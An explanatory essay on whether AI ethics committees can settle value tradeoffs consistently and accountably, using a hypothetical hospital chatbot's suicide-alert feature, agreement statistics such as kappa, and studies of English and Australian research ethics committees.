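# Can committees resolve value tradeoffs in AI deployment consistently and accountably?

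## What consistent and accountable would mean for a committee

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often face value tradeoffs, where serving one value means compromising another. A feature that protects users may reduce their privacy, and a filter that catches harmful speech will also catch some harmless speech. When existing rules don't settle a tradeoff, staff usually escalate the case to a more senior reviewer or a committee. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) cites such committees at Meta, Microsoft and DeepMind, and others that collapsed. It matters to the people affected by a committee's decision whether another committee would have decided the same way, and whether outsiders can see the reasons and contest them.

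### An alert to the family

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions between appointments. Patients tell it things they have not told their doctors, and some write about wanting to die. The product team proposes that when the software detects a risk of suicide, it send a short alert to the patient's next of kin. An alert might bring help in time. It would also reveal to a mother or a husband something the patient had chosen not to tell them, and sometimes the software would be wrong. If a psychiatrist would judge ten of every 100 flagged patients to be in immediate danger, the feature would expose the other ninety in order to reach those ten.

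The hospital's lawyer starts with HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of health information. In *Does HIPAA permit a doctor to contact a patient's family*, HHS, the US health department, explains that a provider may notify relatives of a serious and imminent threat if they are in a position to lessen it and the provider believes in good faith that the warning is necessary. Any duty to warn them comes from professional ethics, state law and the courts. Most states have laws or court decisions on such warnings, and many of these require disclosure. None of these sources specifies what level of confidence a piece of software must reach, or whose good faith counts when no clinician has read the messages.

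The hospital's published principles don help either. They commit it to doing good and to respecting privacy, and the dispute is over how much of one to give up for the other. Nyrup (2021), in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, finds the same problem in the debate over Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Nearly everyone in that debate could accept that health technology should do good, but some governments wanted central databases that might also yield new knowledge about the pandemic, while legal and security experts feared privacy breaches.

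OpenAI has had to settle a similar question. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate one person, who must accept the invitation. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained reviewers assess the situation before any message goes out. The message gives the general reason but no transcript. The design protects privacy at nearly every step, but it limits who the feature can help, because the system has nobody to notify if a user hasn't enrolled. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither the reporter, a ChatGPT user, nor her editor had heard of the feature from ChatGPT, and a colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people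 seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. Such people may be slow to nominate anyone.

The hospital can choose among three designs: no alerts, alerts to a contact the patient has nominated, and automatic alerts to the next of kin. The product team and the head of psychiatry want automatic alerts, but the privacy officer objects. Neither the head of psychiatry nor the privacy officer can overrule the other, so the decision goes to the hospital's AI committee, which discusses it for an hour and rejects automatic alerts.

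### Four meanings of "consistent"

Whether that decision was consistent depends on what the word means. In the most familiar sense, it was consistent if another hospital's committee, reading the same file, would also have said no. Without that agreement, a patient's privacy depends on which committee gets the case. Perry (2023), in *Consistency in Administrative Law*, gives an example from English law. Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey had been in prison for eighteen years for a murder when it emerged that the police had fabricated the evidence. One assessor cut Robinson's compensation by 10 per cent because of his criminal record. A different assessor cut Hickey's by 25 per cent, though Hickey's record was no worse. Hickey appealed as far as the House of Lords and lost. Each deduction was reasonable on its own, and the judges held that the second assessor did not have to follow a figure he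 thought wrong.

A committee can also be inconsistent over time. Global Health Bioethics' *Should ethics committees seek to be consistent* (2012) raises this worry about single committees that see the same research plan at intervals. Suppose the maternity unit asks for the same automatic alerts six months later and the committee says yes. If new figures show far fewer false alarms, the committee has learned something, and as Perry points out, changing one's mind is not irrational. If the only change is who attended the meeting, two groups of patients have been treated differently for no reason.

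Perry nevertheless thinks that a later official should normally treat an earlier decision as a precedent, a reason to decide a like case the same way, even if the later official believes it was mistaken. Suppose the two officials are equally likely to be right. If the later one follows a decision that was right, the result is correct and also fair, since like cases have been decided alike. If the later one departs from a decision that was wrong, the result is correct but no fairer, because fairness never calls for repeating a mistake. Following the earlier decision is therefore as likely to be correct as departing from it, and has the better result when it is correct. The argument does not apply when the later official is more likely to be right. That could often be the case with AI, because after a year of use a committee knows things about a chatbot that nobody could have known at the first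 meeting.

A committee can also work to become more consistent. *Reaching beyond the review of research evidence* describes a group that set priorities for guidelines on disease prevention and whose decisions on tobacco, alcohol, exercise and diet were not always consistent. The group had its executive board compare each new decision with earlier ones. When two conflicted, the group reconsidered them, sometimes with new evidence. Once the decisions were consistent, it wrote down a new principle about the needs of vulnerable groups and applied it from then on.

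Agreement on reasons is separate from both of these. Two hospitals' committees may both refuse automatic alerts, one because too many would be false, the other because the next of kin is sometimes the person the patient is afraid of. If the product team then cuts the false alarms, the first committee will approve the alerts and the second will refuse them again. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, report that several earlier studies found committees relatively consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons. This affects researchers because the most common opinion is a provisional one with a list of required changes, so researchers with similar plans may have to change quite different things. Members of a single body can also agree on verdicts but not reasons, as in the US National Commission of the 1970s,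 whose members agreed on cases without agreeing on principles. Conversely, two committees can list the same worries but weigh them differently and reach different verdicts.

Finally, a verdict can be consistent with the organisation's stated principles, which Perry treats as consistency with a commitment, such as a policy or a promise. If the hospital has told patients that they decide who learns about their health, a committee that always approved automatic alerts would be consistent from case to case but would break that promise each time. This test works only when the principle is definite, because one like "do good" fits approval and refusal equally well. Schuett and colleagues observe that AI principles are necessarily vague and suggest that an ethics board could interpret them, but the board would then be judging whether its own decisions fit the principles.

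Maximum consistency may not be the right goal for a committee. In *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019), Phoebe Friesen and her co-authors describe a "decision-maker's dilemma". A fixed procedure guarantees consistency but excludes many morally relevant facts, while discretion lets those facts in but produces decisions that differ. They compare ethics review with criminal sentencing and favor discretion with safeguards. Discretion is appealing in the chatbot case because a rule that sends an alert whenever the risk score passes a threshold would treat every patient identically, including the one whose next of kin beats her.

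### Measuring agreement

Nobody can detect inconsistency by reading one decision. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist made this point about "noise", his name for unwanted variation in judgment, which he described as a statistical phenomenon. His first recommendation was a noise audit, in which people who do interchangeable jobs judge the same cases. For committees, that means sending the same applications to more than one committee.

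Counting how often two committees agree then flatters them, because committees that approve most things will often agree by accident. Kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator of kappa is the agreement beyond chance that the committees achieved. The denominator, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains, is the agreement beyond chance that they would have achieved if they had agreed on everything. A kappa of 0 means they agreed as often as expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they agreed completely.

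Suppose two committees each see the same 20 applications, each approves 14, and they reach the same verdict on 14.

| | Committee B approves | Committee B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A approves | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Committee A rejects | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The committees agreed on 14 of 20 applications, so observed agreement is 0.70. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* sets out the standard method for calculating chance agreement, which uses each committee's own approval rate. Two committees that each approve 70 per cent of applications at random will both approve 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of them and both reject 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, for a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.12 / 0.42, or 0.286, which means the committees covered less than a third of the distance from chance to complete agreement.

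The figure depends on the definition of chance agreement. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several, including one in which each judge tosses a fair coin, which would put chance agreement at 0.50 and raise kappa in the example to 0.40. A low kappa is also weak evidence of much disagreement when committees approve almost everything. If each committee approved 19 of the 20 and they differed on two, observed agreement would be 0.90, chance agreement 0.905, and kappa slightly below zero.

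Calculating kappa requires a series of cases. When many committees have judged a single case, a simpler measure is pairwise agreement, the share of all possible pairs of committees that reached the same verdict. Five committees make ten pairs. If three approve the chatbot and two refuse it, three pairs agree on approval and one pair agrees on refusal, so pairwise agreement is 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent. That is the lowest possible figure for five committees and two possible verdicts, because three to two is the most even split. Both measures compare only the committees' verdicts, not their reasons.

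### Reasons that outsiders can contest

A committee could make the same decisions as every other committee in the country and still be accountable to nobody. The best-known account of what accountability involves comes from health care, where insurers and public agencies must decide which treatments to pay for. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces this account to a 1997 article by the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* repeats the judgment that the account has arguably become the dominant paradigm in health policy.

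Daniels (2000) explains in *Accountability for reasonableness* why decisions about rationing care should rely on a fair process rather than on principles. Some countries first set up national commissions to write principles for rationing, and critics found the results too general and unclear to use. People reasonably disagree about how much priority the worst off should get, but they may still be able to agree on a fair way of deciding. Nyrup describes this as the difference between a right decision and a legitimate one: someone can accept a "not guilty" verdict after a fair trial while believing that the defendant should have been convicted.

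Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, state four conditions: the grounds for decisions must be public, stakeholders must be able to agree that the reasons are relevant, new evidence and arguments must be able to change the decision, and the first three conditions must be enforced.

For the chatbot, publicity would require the hospital to publish why it rejected automatic alerts: how many false alarms the pilot produced, how much weight the committee gave confidentiality, and why it thought the lives that alerts might save did not outweigh the harm. "There must be no secrets where justice is involved," Daniels writes. The patient records behind the pilot can stay private, because the publicity condition applies only to the reasons for a decision.

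The relevance condition limits which reasons a committee may use. It may consider false alarms, violent relatives, and the risk that patients will stop confiding in the chatbot once they know what it might do, but not a rival hospital's launch date. Nyrup adds that a majority's preference is not enough, because some groups have particular reasons to fear exposure. In the 1980s gay activists at first resisted the reporting of HIV infections by name, arguing that prejudice made a breach of privacy more dangerous for them than for people with other diseases. A patient who has hidden something from a hostile family is in a similar position. Committees can also fall short of the condition without relying on bad reasons. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, a case study of a programme to manage waiting times, found that most of the programme's panels used similar rationales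 but did not try to spell them out or apply them consistently, and it judged the condition only partially satisfied.

An appeal needs someone other than the original decision-makers to review the decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes checking whether the person affected can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in terms already made public. If the committee had approved automatic alerts, a patient whose sister received a false one could ask for all of this, but no remedy could undo the disclosure. An appeal is worth less when the harm is a disclosure, which is a reason to let patients object before the feature goes live.

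The hospital's governing board or a regulator would be responsible for enforcement, with the power to make the committee publish its reasons and hear appeals. That power would not make the committee's decisions binding on the hospital. A committee might meet all four conditions and still be only an adviser, so the product team could read its published reasons and launch the alerts anyway.

The conditions do not settle who sits on the committee, and Nyrup reports that some ethicists have added requirements to hear from everyone affected and to offset differences in power. The number of lay members may also matter, a lesson Daniels draws from a study in which one lay member of a committee on heart treatments was less effective than three lay members of a committee on cancer treatments. The conditions also do not ensure that committees reach the same verdict. A decision is reasonable in this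 sense if it responds to all the relevant concerns, and two committees can respond to the same concerns, publish their reasons, hear every appeal and still reach opposite decisions about the chatbot.

### Research ethics committees as a comparison

Most of the evidence on how committees behave comes from research ethics committees, which must approve research on people before it starts. US law requires institutional review boards (IRBs), as these committees are called there, to review such research, and *Ethics Outside the Box* notes that researchers have studied their decisions since the boards began in the mid-1970s. In England, as Trace and Kolstoe describe the system in 2017, the Health Research Authority oversaw 67 committees, each with up to eighteen expert and lay members. Each committee met monthly and considered about six studies in four hours. The verdict on a study is favourable,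 unfavourable or provisional. Because so many committees do the same job from written applications, a researcher can send one application to a dozen of them and compare their responses. English committees that reviewed identical applications had only a minority of their concerns in common. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI ethics board could act as an IRB with a wider remit, covering safety and ethics in general as well as the protection of research subjects.

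One limit of the comparison is that research ethics committees apply a shared national code, while AI committees have no equivalent. In England, research ethics committees work from ten common review domains, such as informed consent and the balance of risk and benefit, with templates for the review and the minutes. Some people think a committee should only apply such a code evenly, but Trace and Kolstoe reply that new research keeps raising questions that no code has foreseen. For AI, Nyrup cites a count of more than 160 sets of digital ethics guidelines by 2021, from governments, companies, professional bodies and others. If committees with a common code differ over the same application, committees without one would probably differ more, but that is a guess based on the figures for research ethics committees.

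Research ethics committees also judge research, not products. A study has a protocol, a limited group of participants and an end date, and researchers usually handle a tradeoff by explaining it to each participant and asking for consent. Nyrup argues that consent works only where the costs and benefits fall within one person's values. A deployed system often spreads them across a population, so no individual's choice can settle the matter. A product also keeps changing after approval. If the hospital's supplier updated the model in June, the false-alarm rate that the committee studied in March would no longer describe the software in use.

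## English research ethics committees given the same applications

Until the mid-2000s, most of the British evidence on whether research ethics committees agree came from annoyed applicants who had sent one study to many committees and published the contradictory replies. Emma Angell was better placed to study agreement because she was the administrator for the three committees covering Leicestershire, Northamptonshire and Rutland. She could give all three the same applications without telling them which ones were shared.

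### Three committees and eighteen applications

Between February 2004 and February 2005, Angell picked 18 applications to get a spread of study types and a mix of new and experienced applicants, so the sample was not random. The same three committees reviewed each application. One committee, the "lead", wrote the letter that the applicant received, and the other two got the application as a "dummy", mixed in with the rest of the meeting's work. Members had agreed to take part but were not told which application was the dummy, though they might sometimes have guessed. Each committee led on six applications and reviewed twelve dummies. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006) compared the resulting 54 decisions in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*.

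Besides the usual favourable, provisional and unfavourable verdicts, a committee could declare an application "outside remit", meaning that it was not the committee's business.

| Verdicts from the three committees | Number of applications |
|---|---|
| Three provisional | 10 |
| Three unfavourable | 1 |
| Two provisional, one unfavourable | 3 |
| One provisional, two unfavourable | 1 |
| Two provisional, one favourable | 1 |
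| Two provisional, one outside remit | 1 |
| One provisional, one unfavourable, one outside remit | 1 |

All three committees agreed on 11 applications and disagreed on seven. In ten of the 11 cases the shared verdict was "provisional", which committees can agree on while requiring quite different changes. An AI committee that gave most proposals conditional approval would look consistent for the same reason.

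Six of the applications were rejected by at least one committee, but only one was rejected by all three. In each of the other five cases, at least one committee was willing to continue discussions with the applicants.

Kappa puts a number on this. Angell and colleagues counted the single favourable verdict as provisional, which leaves 43 provisional verdicts, 9 unfavourable and 2 outside remit. If two committees drew their verdicts out of a hat in those proportions, they would match about two-thirds of the time:

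(43/54)² + (9/54)² + (2/54)² = 0.663

The three committees' decisions on each application form three pairs, or 54 pairs in all. The decisions matched in 41 of those pairs, a proportion of 0.759. Agreement expected by chance is 0.663, so kappa is (0.759 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663), or about 0.285, close to the 0.286 that Angell and colleagues report.

That figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.06 to 0.73, which is roughly the range of kappa values compatible with the data from 18 applications. A kappa of −0.06 would mean the committees agreed slightly less often than chance would predict, and 0.73 would mean they agreed rather well. The interval includes zero, so the study doesn't prove that such committees do better than chance, but it doesn't prove that they do no better either, since a kappa of 0.5 fits the data at least as well as zero. Angell and colleagues write that agreement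 was "probably better than chance", which is about the strongest conclusion the data support.

The interval is wide because the sample is small and most verdicts were provisional. Still, for seven of the 18 real applications, the verdict depended on which committee reviewed the application. Seven out of 18 can't be treated as a national rate, because the three committees belonged to one health authority, the sample was hand-picked, and the verdicts were harsher than usual. Angell, Bryman and colleagues report in *Never mind the scientific quality, feel the ethics?* that committees nationally rejected about 8 per cent of applications at first review in the winter of 2005 to 2006. In Angell's sample, 17 per cent of the verdicts were rejections.

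### When a difference is not a fault

A follow-up study, *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007), examines the letters rather than the verdicts, comparing the ethical problems that the three committees raised in all 54. Informed consent came up most often, followed by scientific design, the care of participants, confidentiality, recruitment and documentation. Effects on the wider community came up least often. The committees differed both in the problems they identified and in the remedies they recommended. The paper nevertheless argues against treating inconsistency as a sign of incompetence or caprice, and suggests that some principles have become more firmly established in committees' routines than others.

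Angell and colleagues, borrowing from earlier writers, distinguished in 2006 between two reasons committees may differ. Their members may make different moral judgments, which might be unavoidable or even good, or someone may have been careless, irrational or had a conflict of interest, which is never good. Two committees disagree morally if one thinks a small payment puts pressure on poor participants and the other thinks it merely compensates them for their time. But if one committee notices that the information sheet leaves out a risk and the other doesn't, the second has made a mistake.

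A letter that doesn't mention the payment rarely shows whether the committee considered it and found it harmless or never considered it at all. So the defence of inconsistency is sound in principle but hard to apply to any actual pair of letters.

Committees may also differ over what their job is. Angell, Bryman and colleagues read 141 letters from across the UK in which committees had asked for changes or refused approval, and found scientific criticisms in 104 of them, including complaints about sample sizes, muddled research questions and missing statistics. Such criticisms appeared in all 23 outright rejections, in 24 of the 26 letters on studies that received a provisional opinion and were later rejected, and in 51 of the 85 on studies that received a provisional opinion and were later approved. Under the official guidance, extra scientific review was not the committees' task, but they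 had to satisfy themselves that someone had reviewed the science adequately. Two committees that emphasised different parts of this guidance could easily reach different verdicts on the same scientifically weak study without disagreeing about values.

### The Shared Ethical Debate exercises

The Health Research Authority, which runs the English committees, has its own version of Angell's experiment, called Shared Ethical Debate, which it uses as an internal audit. A few times a year it has taken a real application that had already been reviewed and, with the researchers' permission, sent it to a group of committees, around twenty in recent rounds. Each committee discusses the application at a meeting and sends in its minutes. McWhirter and Eckstein describe a newer exercise of the same kind with Australian committees in *Data Sharing for Secondary Research in Australia*.

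In early 2016 the Authority asked Samantha Trace and Simon Kolstoe to analyse two of these exercises, numbers 19 and 20. Exercise 19 concerned a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. The trial had a conventional design, with a placebo and random allocation, but its subject made committees uneasy. Of the 15 committees that took part, nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one.

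Of the fifteen committees that reviewed the herbal medicine trial, nine gave provisional opinions, which asked for changes, and six rejected it. Of the 105 possible pairs of committees, 51 (49 per cent) reached the same verdict, made up of 36 pairs that gave provisional opinions and 15 that rejected the trial. With two possible verdicts, the lowest possible figure for fifteen committees is 47 per cent, from a split of eight to seven, so the committees were almost as divided as they could be on whether to reject the trial. Trace and Kolstoe note that the minutes left it unclear why some committees rejected the study and others asked for changes. A rejected applicant could therefore have read all of the committee's reasons without learning what decided the outcome.

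Exercise 20 tested a "safer sleep box" for newborn babies who share a bed with a parent. Of the 20 committees that took part, 15 gave provisional opinions and five gave unfavourable ones, so 115 of the 190 possible pairs of committees agreed, or 61 per cent. The rejections here had recognisable grounds, either the safety of the box or the inclusion of vulnerable young mothers. Other committees considered the same mothers a necessary part of the research. This disagreement is closer to a real value tradeoff, because leaving vulnerable people out of a study protects them from its risks but also means that nobody learns whether the product works for them.

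Both sets of figures should be given less weight for two reasons. The committees knew they were taking part in an exercise, and Trace and Kolstoe thought that some had overcompensated while others had curiously little to say. More seriously, the committees could not talk to the researchers as they normally would. Some objections to the herbal trial concerned matters the applicants had already tried to address, such as the purity of the herbs. A short conversation might have resolved those objections, and might also have prevented a few of the rejections.

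### Counting shared concerns

Trace and Kolstoe were more interested in the committees' reasons than in their verdicts, so they sorted every comment in the minutes into themes. In exercise 19, 15 committees raised 130 different themes about a single application, and only eight of those came up in more than half of the committees. Fourteen committees queried the trial's objectives and outcomes, and ten worried about side effects or worsening infections. The numbers drop quickly after that. The information sheet alone accounted for 37 themes, including requests to reword it, and most of these came up in only a few committees or fewer. In exercise 20, the committees raised 87 themes, and Trace and Kolstoe counted 14 as widely shared.

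They then turned this into a score. A "top theme" is one that more than half of the committees discussed, and each committee's score is

score = top themes the committee raised / all themes the committee raised

The score runs from 0, for a committee that raised no widely shared concerns, to 1, for a committee that raised only those. The average was 0.23 in exercise 19, on a herbal medicine, meaning that fewer than a quarter of a typical committee's points were also made by most of the others. The average was 0.35 in exercise 20 and 0.32 in a separate exercise with a trial in premature babies. Only one committee across the three exercises scored above 0.5.

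Those low numbers support the claim that committees spend much of their time on matters that similar committees ignore, but the score is a flawed measure of consistency.

The score favours committees that raise few themes. The top scorer in exercise 19 raised nine themes, four of them widely shared, for a score of 0.44. Another committee raised seven of the eight widely shared themes but scored only 0.19 because it also raised 30 others. If the aim is to find committees that overlook what other committees consider important, the score ranks these two in the wrong order. Counting how many of the widely shared themes each committee raised would avoid this problem. By that measure, the average committee in exercise 19 raised five of the eight, or 63 per cent. But this figure overstates agreement between committees, because the definition of a widely shared theme guarantees that it will exceed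 50 per cent.

The score also gives every theme equal weight. One of the top themes in exercise 20 was typing errors, grammar and formatting in the information sheet, which 12 of the 20 committees mentioned. Two committees raised their scores as much by both spotting the typos as by both asking how researchers would protect confidentiality. A committee would score lower for spotting a serious danger that every other committee missed.

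A smaller difficulty is that four of the 14 top themes in exercise 20 came up in exactly half of the committees, although the definition calls for more than half. Applying the definition strictly would leave ten, and scores would fall. The number of themes also depends on how finely the person reading the minutes divides them into themes, and the minutes varied a good deal in quality. Trace and Kolstoe advise against reading much into differences between exercises, because a contentious study will draw widely varying comments from any group of committees. They see more use in comparing committees within one exercise, to find outliers that might need training.

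The worst problem is that the score ignores which side a committee took. Trace and Kolstoe did not distinguish between positive, neutral and negative comments because they only wanted to know what committees talked about. Two committees that discussed the same proposal and reached opposite conclusions therefore count as agreeing. In the exercise with premature babies, for example, the only theme that every committee raised was the one they disagreed about.

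### Opt-out consent for premature babies

Researchers outside the Authority ran that exercise with its help. Premature babies often need blood transfusions. Some doctors stop milk feeds around a transfusion because they fear that feeding raises the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a gut disease that affects about one in 20 very premature babies and kills about a third of those who get it. Other doctors think that stopping feeds is more dangerous, and nobody knows who is right. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) describes a planned trial called WHEAT, which would settle the question by randomly allocating about 4,500 babies to one practice or the other.

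Consent was the contentious part. Staff would explain the trial to parents, usually within a day of the baby's admission, and give them a two-page information sheet. The baby would be in the trial unless the parents objected, and they could pull out at any time without giving a reason.

Enrolling babies by default involves a value tradeoff. It produces a larger and less skewed sample, and so a better answer for future babies, but gives parents less control over what happens to their own. The researchers had a good case for default enrolment. Both practices were already in routine use, and in ordinary care no one asks parents which they prefer. Trials that require active consent tend to enrol healthier participants than the patients they are meant to help. Asking parents for a formal decision can also frighten them into refusing something that carries no extra risk. But a parent who has said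 nothing has not necessarily agreed, especially on the first day in intensive care. The hospital chatbot involves a similar choice, since automatic alerts that patients can switch off are opt-out, while alerts to a contact the patient has nominated are opt-in.

Gale and colleagues tested committees' views on this with far better blinding than the Authority's own exercises. The Authority invited 88 committees to take part in an exercise without saying when it would happen, and 27 agreed. Twelve of them received the WHEAT application through the usual online system, where it looked like any other application. Four committee coordinators realised that the same study had gone to several committees, and the Authority swore them to secrecy. The researchers attended meetings or answered the phone as they would for a real application. They agreed to minor requests but defended the opt-out design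 and three other features to every committee, using standard wording. The main weakness is that 61 committees declined to take part, for unknown reasons.

Nine committees approved the trial in the end and three rejected it. All three rejections turned on opt-out consent.

The nine committees that gave approval held a range of views on opt-out consent. Four raised no concern. Three wanted better paperwork, such as a record of the parents' decision or a form for them to keep. Another asked for more justification but accepted a card explaining how to withdraw. The last one first wrote that the opt-out design did not seem ethical because it gave parents "a subtle push towards taking part", but changed its mind when the researchers sent more evidence.

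All three rejections concerned opt-out consent, but the committees gave somewhat different reasons. The first accepted that opt-out consent could be justified in some studies, though not in this one, and feared that the design would suggest to parents that the trial carried no risk. The second said researchers should ask parents for consent because there was time to do so. The third said that it did not recognise opt-out consent as a concept and called it "recruitment without consent". A researcher with a safer or more urgent trial might have persuaded the first committee, but it's hard to imagine what would have persuaded the third.

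More dialogue would probably not have removed the disagreement. All three committees that said no had spoken to a researcher, either at the meeting or by phone, while the two that had not spoken to anyone both approved. These numbers are far too small to show that conversation makes things worse, but the rejections clearly did not result from a misunderstanding that a phone call could have cleared up. WHEAT is the best evidence in the English material on this point, because the committees had the same facts and arguments and a quarter of them still said no.

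Gale and colleagues were concerned that the three committees seemed to give less weight to the views of parents and health professionals, who had helped to design the trial and supported its consent process. Gale and colleagues were the applicants, and a committee might fairly reply that its job is to protect the parents who were not consulted. Neither side made an obvious error, so this looks like the kind of moral disagreement that Angell and colleagues thought might be unavoidable.

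| Exercise | Committees | Final verdicts available | Pairs agreeing | Lowest possible | Average theme score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19, herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51 of 105 (49%) | 47% | 0.23 |
| 20, sleep box | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 115 of 190 (61%) | 47% | 0.35 |
| WHEAT | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 39 of 66 (59%) | 45% | 0.32 |

Unlike the other rows, the WHEAT row records final decisions, made after the committees and researchers had exchanged letters. By Gale and colleagues' count, eleven of the twelve committees first asked for a written response and one rejected the study, so 55 of the 66 pairs matched, or 83 per cent. Trace and Kolstoe count one immediate approval in the first round, which would lower the figure to 68 per cent. On either count, agreement fell once the committees had to approve or reject the study, so the provisional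 opinions had hidden some disagreement. Angell's study and both of the Authority's exercises stop at the first stage, so they may well overstate how far committees agree on final decisions. However, some of the rejections in the Authority's exercises might have softened if the researchers had been able to reply, which would tend to make those exercises understate final agreement.

Under British rules one committee decides for the whole country, so a real applicant would have received only one of those twelve decisions. Gale and colleagues point out that this largely hides inconsistency. They advise researchers whose study is rejected to send it to another committee with a fuller justification, as the Authority's guidance allows. If committees were assigned at random from these twelve, the first would approve WHEAT 75 per cent of the time, and a second try with one of the other eleven would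 raise the overall chance of approval to 95 per cent. Resubmission helps applicants who drew a strict committee, but parents who would have preferred a strict one have no equivalent remedy, because nobody resubmits an approved study. The option therefore makes the system more lenient as well as more consistent.

WHEAT went ahead as a pilot, and *The WHEAT pilot trial* sets out the same opt-out design. But when researchers interviewed parents and staff, they found that staff had been asking parents for spoken consent. According to *Challenges of a simplified opt-out consent process*, this was partly because the records called for an active entry about consent, and partly because staff were used to running trials that way. In practice, then, the wards were doing something close to what the three committees that found the opt-out design unacceptable had asked for. Committees judge a written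 plan, but the people who carry it out can shift the balance between the values without telling anyone.

### Have the committees become more consistent?

Trace and Kolstoe returned to the subject a year later, after more than twenty Shared Ethical Debate exercises had taken place. In *Reviewing code consistency is important* (2018), they write that, broadly speaking, committees' decisions had become more consistent over time, while the reasons in their minutes continued to vary widely. They found it puzzling that committees could discuss the same project so differently and still reach essentially the same conclusion.

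The claim about reasons fits the rest of the English evidence. The claim about verdicts is harder to assess because the two-page commentary gives no counts for the earlier exercises. Exercises 19 and 20 came late in the series, and the verdicts in exercise 19 were split almost evenly between two options. It is hard to see how committees could have agreed much less before, unless their decisions had been spread across all three verdicts. Each exercise also used a different study, so committees could have appeared to improve simply because the applications got easier. Trace and Kolstoe had raised that problem themselves in 2017.

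If the trend is real, committees may be agreeing more often because they give more provisional verdicts, rather than because they think more alike. A provisional verdict suits almost any application and commits a committee to very little, so committees could agree on it whatever they had discussed. Like the members of the US National Commission, they could reach the same decision without agreeing on the reasons.

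The Authority's main remedies have been templates and training. Committees record their discussions under standard headings, which are meant to direct them to the same issues. The minutes in exercise 20 suggest that this has had limited success. Committees would write under a heading that no issues had arisen, then list issues on that subject among the reasons for their decision. Some of the staff who took the minutes disliked the template and preferred to record the meeting as it happened. In exercises 14 to 18, the administrator who wrote the report remarked that committees had not explicitly referred to the Authority's existing guidance on the topics. Trace and Kolstoe conclude that committees do take account of such guidance, but haphazardly.

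More recent changes address smaller problems. The Health Research Authority's *HRA User Satisfaction Report* (2023) responds to applicants who were surprised by how many queries arrived by letter after nobody had raised them at the meeting. It mentions a shorter review form, quality standards for participant information, and a new workbook that instructs chairs to raise significant questions in the meeting. The quality standards seem well aimed, since many of the scattered themes in exercise 19 were about wording. They could remove a lot of inconsistency that has nothing to do with values, but they would not have helped with WHEAT, where the committees were not arguing about wording.

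A rule can settle that kind of question, and one now does for some trials. Since 28 April 2026, British trials that compare medicines already in routine use can apply for simplified consent. The Health Research Authority's guidance rules out opt-out recruitment in these trials because the amended regulations do not let anyone presume consent. WHEAT compares feeding practices rather than medicines, so the rule would not cover it. Where the rule does apply, committees should now agree about opt-out consent, since the law has made the decision for them. In the WHEAT exercise, the view that consent must be explicit lost by nine to three, so a system that told committees to follow the majority would have produced the opposite rule.

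The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), which took effect on the same day, relies on softer methods for everything else. Members must complete set training modules to make review consistent across the service, and the document encourages them to sit in on other committees to learn from their reviews. It tells committees not to reconsider the quality of the science, which may narrow the old disagreement about what their job is. Trace and Kolstoe had instead wanted committees with the expertise to judge the science properly, because in their experience weak studies often reached an ethics committee and nobody else would stop them if the committee did not. The document also renames the provisional opinion a "favourable opinion subject to conditions", but the committee can still reject the application after giving one, so a count of these opinions is not a count of final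 approvals.

Outsiders can see only part of this process. Committees must publish a summary and the outcome of every study they review. Their meetings are closed to the public, but people can apply to observe. Observers sign a confidentiality agreement and do not see the application. Gale and colleagues had asked for a searchable collection of past decisions, which would be more useful because a committee reviewing a study with opt-out consent could see how others had handled it.

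The Health Research Authority's *Quality assurance* page still listed Shared Ethical Debate in April 2026. The page describes the purpose as finding consensus on issues where committees or managers have asked for guidance or training, and it gives no results. The Authority does publish figures on speed. Its *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* reports a median of 29 days to a final opinion for commercially sponsored studies and 28 days for the rest, against a target of 60.

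## Eighteen Australian committees and one request to reuse patient data

Australia held its first exercise like England's in early 2025. In *Clinical Research Data Sharing Frameworks*, Warren, McWhirter and Eckstein (2025) used a mock application to ask research ethics committees whether researchers could reuse data about the parents of premature babies. Some committees saw a request backed by the parents' earlier consent and others saw one without it. The project belonged to Clinical Trials: Impact and Quality (CT:IQ), an Australian clinical trials organisation, and the report includes the application and many quotations from the committees.

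### Using data without asking again

The invented application concerned a 2018 trial of two oxygen levels for resuscitating babies born before 32 weeks. Researchers had phoned the mothers when the babies were six and twelve months old to ask about their health, relationships, finances and state of mind. Another research group now wanted to pool each mother's answers with data from dozens of other studies to find out what predicts a poor quality of life in parents of babies born this early. Names, addresses and contact details would be removed or replaced with codes. The research would mainly benefit future parents, at the expense of the privacy of mothers who had answered personal questions for a different purpose.

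Requests like this are common. Eckstein (2023) gives the example of a research group that has studied genetic risks for prostate cancer and is later asked to contribute its data to a study of treatment. If the original consent doesn't cover the new use, the group must go back to the participants or ask a committee to waive the consent requirement. If the committee grants the waiver, participants usually won't know that their data is being reused.

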